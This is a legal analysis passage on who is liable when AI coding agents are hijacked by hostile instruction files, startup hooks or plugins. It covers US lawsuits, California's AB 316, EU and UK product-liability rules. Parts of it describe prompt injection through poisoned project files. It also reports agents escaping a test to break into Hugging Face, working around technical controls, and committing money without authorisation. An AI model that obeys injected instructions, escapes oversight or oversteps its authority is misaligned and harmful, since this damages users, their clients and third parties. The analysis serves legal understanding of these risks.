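*Mobley* is useful to the client mainly as an example of a court that did not accept a vendor's claim that the customer makes the decisions. Lin's reasoning depends on the word "agent" in discrimination laws, which do not cover the theft of cloud keys.

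### Strict liability or negligence?

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) covers a central dispute over whether AI companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause, or only for harm they carelessly failed to prevent. The case for the first option, strict liability, is that a developer can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else and can spread the cost through its prices. Victims also wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a complicated system. The main objection is that developers would end up paying for harm from risks that users knowingly took, and might hold back useful products.

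Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University argues that victims don't always need to see inside the system to prove fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. She thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for businesses that deploy their models badly.

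Calo's prediction would matter less to the victim of a hostile settings file than to most people harmed by AI, because researchers can trace exactly which program started and when. The victim could therefore prove negligence without explaining a model's behaviour. Negligence is harder to prove with an instruction file, and Lior's inference is weaker. A car that runs a red light has usually made a mistake, but an agent that obeys a forged instruction may have been unable to tell it from a genuine one.

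Herbosch believes existing law can handle today's agents with some adjustments. He would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, making developers strictly liable for it, and hold users responsible to the extent that they can understand the risks. He also suggests using a method from medical cases, in which a victim recovers the loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant's fault caused it. For a $50,000 loss, the client would get $40,000 if a sandbox would have stopped the attack 80% of the time, or $6,800 if a better warning would have worked 13.6% of the time. This seems fairer than awarding everything or nothing, but courts have mostly confined the method to medicine, and not every state accepts it even there.

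Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants courts to examine the log of a session and classify the step that caused the harm:

- If the person controlled each step, ordinary product law applies.
- If the person set a goal and the agent chose an unauthorised way to reach it, the agent resembles an independent contractor, and liability may fall on the developer or the company that deployed it.
- If the agent pursued a new goal that nobody had given it, the developer is strictly liable for a design defect.

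In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats this as an unauthorised way to reach an authorised goal.

Poisoned files don't fit neatly into these categories. A startup hook runs without any decision by the model, so ordinary product law would presumably apply. An instruction to install a malicious package could fall into either of the other categories. If the attacker presents the package as part of setting up the project, the log will show a plausible connection to the user's task, and the developer may avoid strict liability. A cruder attack would have no such connection. Under Yao's scheme, a developer could therefore be treated more leniently when the attack was more convincing, which may be fair to the developer but doesn't help the victim.

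Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent would have to get confirmation before high-risk actions, check that it is still following the user's goals and keep reliable logs. A user who knowingly chose an autonomous mode could bear more of the fault, but that argument would be weak against someone whose agent started in auto mode by default. The logging requirement could matter more in practice, because missing logs could count against the company that controlled them. Claude Code stores its transcripts on the user's computer, so the two sides would probably dispute who controlled them.

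Mukherjee and Chang propose instead that courts use an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people responsible for it. Their framework, called Operational Agency, treats the system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for care. A graph connects the system to its developers, deployers and users so that a court can divide the blame among them. The framework would not give AI legal rights or duties.

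In a case about a poisoned file, the agent's safety features are the most useful factor in this framework, because a court could ask why the agent accepted a stranger's settings. The agent's goals are less useful, because a hijacked agent pursues the attacker's goals, which show little about the vendor's intent. Neither this framework nor Yao's would help the client overcome the economic loss rule.

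### AB 316 and the bills in Congress

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The Senate briefing found no case in which that defence had succeeded. It cites a failed attempt by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Business groups feared that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

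If Claude Code obeyed a hostile CLAUDE.md, AB 316 would prevent Anthropic from arguing in its defense that the model had acted on its own. The freelancer couldn't use that defense either, because the law also applies to people who use AI. Anthropic could still blame the attacker and the freelancer, and those arguments are stronger. AB 316 would have almost no effect in a case about a startup hook, because the model didn't do anything.

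Congress has several proposals but doesn't seem to have passed any. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Depending on how the bill defines "operator", the term could include a freelancer whose agent an attacker had hijacked. Any such law should exempt people who were themselves victims.

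A September draft of a Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, which could help the client show that a vendor owed it protection. But the draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and AB 316 might be one of them. A House Democrat released a separate draft on 7 October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

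### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

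The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a large number of people. It wants court orders, the return of money gained through misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

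A non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had already sued OpenAI over the same attack. The suit relies partly on California's anti-hacking law and cites AB 316, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST is seeking a court order against further break-ins but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

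In a smaller case, a paying ChatGPT user who owns a bridal design business is suing OpenAI over allegedly inaccurate business and legal advice, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*.

| Case | Like a poisoned file | Unlike a poisoned file |
|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | The vendor says that its customers decide | Concerns discrimination, with no attacker |
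| California v. OpenAI | Agents broke into outside systems, allegedly because of poor safeguards | OpenAI was running its own test, with no outside attacker and no trust dialog |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Tests whether a developer is responsible for its agents' hacking | Same test, and no claim for damages |
| Florida and Lines suits | Treat AI software as a product | Concern ChatGPT, not a coding agent |
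| Bridal designer v. OpenAI | A paying business user is suing the vendor | Concerns advice, not a program that ran on the user's computer |

California's suit could still help later victims, although a penalty paid to the state wouldn't restore the client's database. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and described it as evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That statement would make it harder for a vendor to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent doing serious damage.

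The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is also examining AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its 2016 settlement with the router maker ASUS is closer to a case about a poisoned file than any in the table. The FTC charged that ASUS had promised security while selling routers with serious flaws, which attackers had used to reach customers' files. ASUS had to set up a security programme and accept independent audits for 20 years. A similar order against a coding-agent vendor could force the vendor to change an unsafe default, even if the freelancer's client could not prove a claim for damages.

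## Who would be liable under European and British law?

The families who lost their photographs would have a better claim in the European Union than in California, but the company that stored the photographs would gain very little. The difference comes from the Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), which imposes strict liability. A victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

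The Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the original wording, "after 9 December". The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the date back a day. Without that change, neither directive would have covered products that reached the market on 9 December, because the 1985 directive stops covering new products that day.

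### Software as a product

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, so European victims won't have to argue about whether a program is tangible. This includes AI systems, according to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the rules. The company that develops an agent is its manufacturer, even if it gives the agent away as part of its business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is a manufacturer too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

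The new rules might not cover existing agents for a while. Claude Code and Codex came out in 2025, and the old directive still governs products released before the new rules' start date. An update brings a product under the new rules if the update is a "substantial modification", which roughly means that it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen and makes it more dangerous. A small bug fix wouldn't qualify, but a new model that acts with much less supervision might.

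A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) similarly treats a minor new version as having reached the market on the same day as the original. The guidance concerns a different law, so it doesn't settle the point, but a vendor would probably cite it.

### When is a coding agent defective?

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, how other products might affect it, and any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. A security hole can be a defect in itself.

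Some of Claude Code's old startup flaws would be fairly easy cases. If a hostile project can start a program before the user has answered the trust dialog, the agent lacks a protection the dialog appears to offer.

The freelancer's case is harder, because the freelancer accepted the dialog. The vendor would argue that it had asked a clear question, and that its users are programmers who know that strangers' code can be dangerous. The recitals weaken this defence, because under them a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make through lack of concentration. Anthropic's own experiment with paid testers is good evidence that users make such mistakes.

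The families couldn't win just by showing that a safer agent exists. Neither Codex's separate review of hooks nor a later fix to Claude Code would by itself make an earlier version of Claude Code defective.

No vendor can fully prevent prompt injection through hostile instruction files. A manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence looks weak here because vendors themselves warn about prompt injection, and the defence doesn't cover known defects that nobody can fix. The vendor would do better to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a level of safety that no company can provide. The families could reply that, according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Courts could reasonably accept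 either argument.

### Updates, attackers and contracts

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a security update, while the product is still under its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If a new version brings back an old flaw, as one version of Claude Code did, the manufacturer can't use this defence.

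The Directive doesn't oblige a company to provide updates, but a company that stops providing them may have to pay for the resulting harm. This rule might have applied to Google's decision not to fix Plugin4Shell in Gemini CLI, but existing copies of Gemini CLI predate the new rules, so Google is probably not liable under them.

Under the Directive, the vendor also can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker, as it could in many American states. If its defective agent helped cause a family's loss, it could owe all of the compensation. Mistakes by the freelancer and the client wouldn't reduce that amount, because they are third parties. A court could reduce it only for the family's own fault, which might include keeping no second copy of irreplaceable photographs.

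Contract terms cannot limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so a $100 cap would not limit the families' claim. But the rule protects only the injured person, so a vendor could still try to enforce an indemnity against the freelancer if national law allows it.

### Proving the claim

A family would have to trace its loss from the agent, through the freelancer's laptop, to the client's database. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which might include internal discussions of why Claude Code's trust dialog stopped mentioning MCP servers.

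The court must presume that the agent was defective if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the family has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The vendor can rebut all these presumptions.

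The best evidence may be Claude Code's transcript, which, if it survives, is on the freelancer's computer. The Directive's disclosure rules cover only the claimant and the defendant, so a family that sued only the vendor would have to rely on national procedural rules to get the freelancer's records.

### Volunteers, text files and marketplaces

The developer of a free plugin faces little risk of liability under the Directive, which exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting code in a public repository doesn't by itself make it commercial. Software is commercial if the developer charges for it or supplies it in exchange for personal data that they use for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) reports that the German draft law also treats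 software offered for personal data as commercial.

A vendor doesn't get the exemption merely by publishing its agent's source code, since it still supplies the agent as part of a business. If the vendor builds a volunteer's code into the agent, the vendor, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code.

A skill that contains only written instructions may not be a product under the Directive, which doesn't cover information, such as the content of an e-book, or "the mere source code of software". A SKILL.md file reads like a document, but an agent carries out its instructions much as a computer runs a program. Treating a paid skill as software therefore seems more sensible, although the Directive's wording makes this uncertain.

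Vendors may be responsible for someone else's plugin if they present it as part of the agent. The recitals give the example of a television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. Vendors aren't responsible just because their agents can load a plugin or because the vendors recommend certain brands. A plugin that a vendor has reviewed and listed in its own marketplace falls between these cases.

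An online marketplace that only connects buyers and sellers has more limited liability. It can be liable only if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, had supplied the product. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company within a month of the victim's request.

### What the client and the families could recover

Suppose everyone in the freelancer's example is in an EU country that has adopted the Directive, that the new rules cover the agent, and that a court finds the agent defective.

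| Loss | Recoverable from the vendor under the Directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The client's $50,000 | No | Only natural persons can claim, and the client is a company |
| The freelancer's cost of replacing the keys | No | The keys were for work, and the attacker copied them without destroying them |
| The freelancer's debt to the client | No | Purely financial loss |
| The cost of restoring the families' photographs | Probably | Destruction of private data |
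| The photographs' sentimental value | In some countries | National law decides whether to compensate it |

The Directive excludes property only if it is used exclusively for work, but it excludes data used even partly for work. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) blurs this difference by saying that victims can recover for data not used exclusively for professional purposes. If the attacker's program had ruined the freelancer's laptop, which also held family files, the freelancer could claim for the laptop and the family files but not for a spreadsheet used for both home and business. The court might reduce the award because the freelancer had trusted the folder.

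The vendor might argue that the families' photographs were professional data too, because the client stored them as part of its business. That reading would exclude almost every private file in a commercial cloud service, which can't be the rule's purpose, but a court would have to decide.

Most of the families' claims would be small. If 2,000 families each spent €60 on rescanning old prints, the total would be €120,000. The old directive's €500 threshold for property damage would have hindered such claims, but the new directive has no threshold. Hardly anyone would go to court over €60, but national law may let a consumer organisation sue on behalf of all the families. A family with its own backup would probably have no financial loss to claim.

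The families would have fewer rights if the attacker had copied the photographs without deleting them, because the Directive leaves data leaks to privacy law. The same would be true of stealing money from their bank accounts, because that loss would be purely financial. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

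The client would have to rely on its contract with the freelancer or on national negligence law, which varies. French law, for example, is more open than German law to claims for purely financial loss. The families could also sue the client for breach of contract, and a court might strike out the client's liability cap as unfair to consumers.

Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that online software sold only to businesses is largely outside the Directive. That is slightly too broad for coding agents, because people who have never used one can claim for private data that an agent helped to destroy. But most people use coding agents for work, so the Directive will not cover many of the most likely victims.

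### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. From that date, products must have "a secure by default configuration" and no "known exploitable vulnerabilities", according to the text reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide.

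The Act almost certainly covers coding agents. The European Commission's draft guidance includes standalone computer programs if people can be expected to connect them to a device or network. The Act also covers a plugin if someone supplies it commercially, but a volunteer who shares open-source code in a public repository isn't placing it on the market.

What counts as a secure default is less clear. The trust dialogs that Adversa AI tested in May hardly qualify, since a careless press of Enter was enough to start a project's MCP servers. A vendor could reply that nothing runs until the user agrees, and that the Act ties these requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment.

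Read literally, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep every coding agent off the market because of prompt injection. Regulators will presumably apply it only to specific flaws that a vendor could have fixed.

National authorities enforce the Act, which doesn't itself entitle the families to compensation. It should still make their claim easier, because a court can presume a product is defective under the Product Liability Directive if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. From December 2027, showing that an agent's default settings broke the Act could be enough to establish a defect, unless the vendor proved there wasn't one.

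Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities about severe incidents and about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to law4devs, a compliance site. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the duty extends to products that were already on the market, so it covers existing coding agents.

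A tampered release like Amazon Q 1.84.0 would probably count as a severe incident. But vendors can fix a flaw that only researchers have exploited without reporting it under this rule. They would have had to report Plugin4Shell, which AIR disclosed six days after reporting began, only if they knew that attackers were using it.

### National delays and Italy's decree

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and most will probably miss the deadline. Eversheds Sutherland reported in November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve other countries had started, while 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Ireland's government says it will be on time but had published no draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

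Until a country writes a directive into its national law, its residents generally can't enforce it against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the Directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to sue the government for the delay, but neither is a good substitute for a clear claim against the vendor.

The national versions also differ, although the Directive is supposed to create uniform rules. Finland and Sweden, for example, have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for when technical difficulty helps a claimant. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that such differences could create extra risks for companies that operate in several countries.

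Italy has separately given people harmed by AI some new procedural rights. Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, creates no new strict liability, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. The decree lets a court order the other side or a third party to disclose evidence about how an AI system worked, including its logs. An Italian family could therefore ask for the freelancer's transcripts, if they still existed. A third party that refuses without good reason faces a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000.

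The decree could help the client too, because it applies to contract claims and to anyone harmed by an AI system. The client could require the freelancer to say within 30 days whether they have liability insurance, and then sue the insurer directly. The policy's limit and exclusions would still apply, but the insurer is more likely than a freelancer to be able to pay $50,000.

Under the decree, courts also presume that a breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, caused the harm. This presumption seems less useful here because the Act's strictest rules concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, which probably don't include ordinary programming. The EU has also postponed those rules until at least December 2027.

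### British law and the Law Commission's proposals

Great Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European directive. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the Act applies to physical products supplied to consumers, so it probably doesn't cover a downloaded coding agent. The families and the client would have to sue in contract or negligence. English negligence law restricts claims for purely financial loss, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat deleted files as damaged property.

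The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has drafted a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* reports that the draft covers negligence and the 1987 Act, and that the consultation closed in February 2026. Such a statement may guide judges but doesn't change the law.

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, may bring about a larger change. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) left open whether software should count as a product. On 8 October 2026 the Commission provisionally proposed that software and AI systems should count, including those that people download. The Law Commission's *Product liability* also lists compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, possible liability for online marketplaces, and a presumption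 of defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to get. These proposals would help the families much more than the client, because the regime is designed for consumers.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate, so British families are unlikely to benefit soon.

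Northern Ireland is an exception, because its post-Brexit arrangements require it to adopt the EU Directive by 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September. Once Northern Ireland adopts the Directive, a family in Belfast could have a claim that a family in Liverpool lacks, even if both lost photographs from the same database.

### Should liability go further?

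The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in the second half of 2025 amid worries about over-regulation, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). The proposal covered businesses as well as individuals, so it might have helped the freelancer's client.

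Members of the European Parliament disagreed on 22 October 2026 over whether to revive such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to pay for harm as other manufacturers do. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger, although the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger.

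Van Sparrentak has a better argument for a law that covers testing and development. A manufacturer isn't liable under the Directive for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. If an unreleased agent escaped from a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the Directive might not apply. Even if it did, it wouldn't cover the company's business losses.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has also said the Act is enough. The Act lets regulators demand information and fine companies, but these powers don't compensate someone who has lost a database. Compensation still depends mostly on national law, as Ganado Advocates point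 out.

A more persuasive objection to wider liability is that one flaw can affect every user of an agent on the same day. A vendor liable for all of its users' business losses couldn't predict the total, and might charge much more or withdraw the product. The EU cited a related concern, the risk of too many lawsuits, as a reason for excluding professional data.

However, a small company like the client never agreed to the vendor's terms and couldn't have changed the agent's defaults. Lawmakers could extend the vendor's strict liability to cover harm to small businesses from code that the agent's own program started, and cap each claim. A cap of €50,000, for instance, would cover most or all of the client's loss without making the vendor insure its largest customers.
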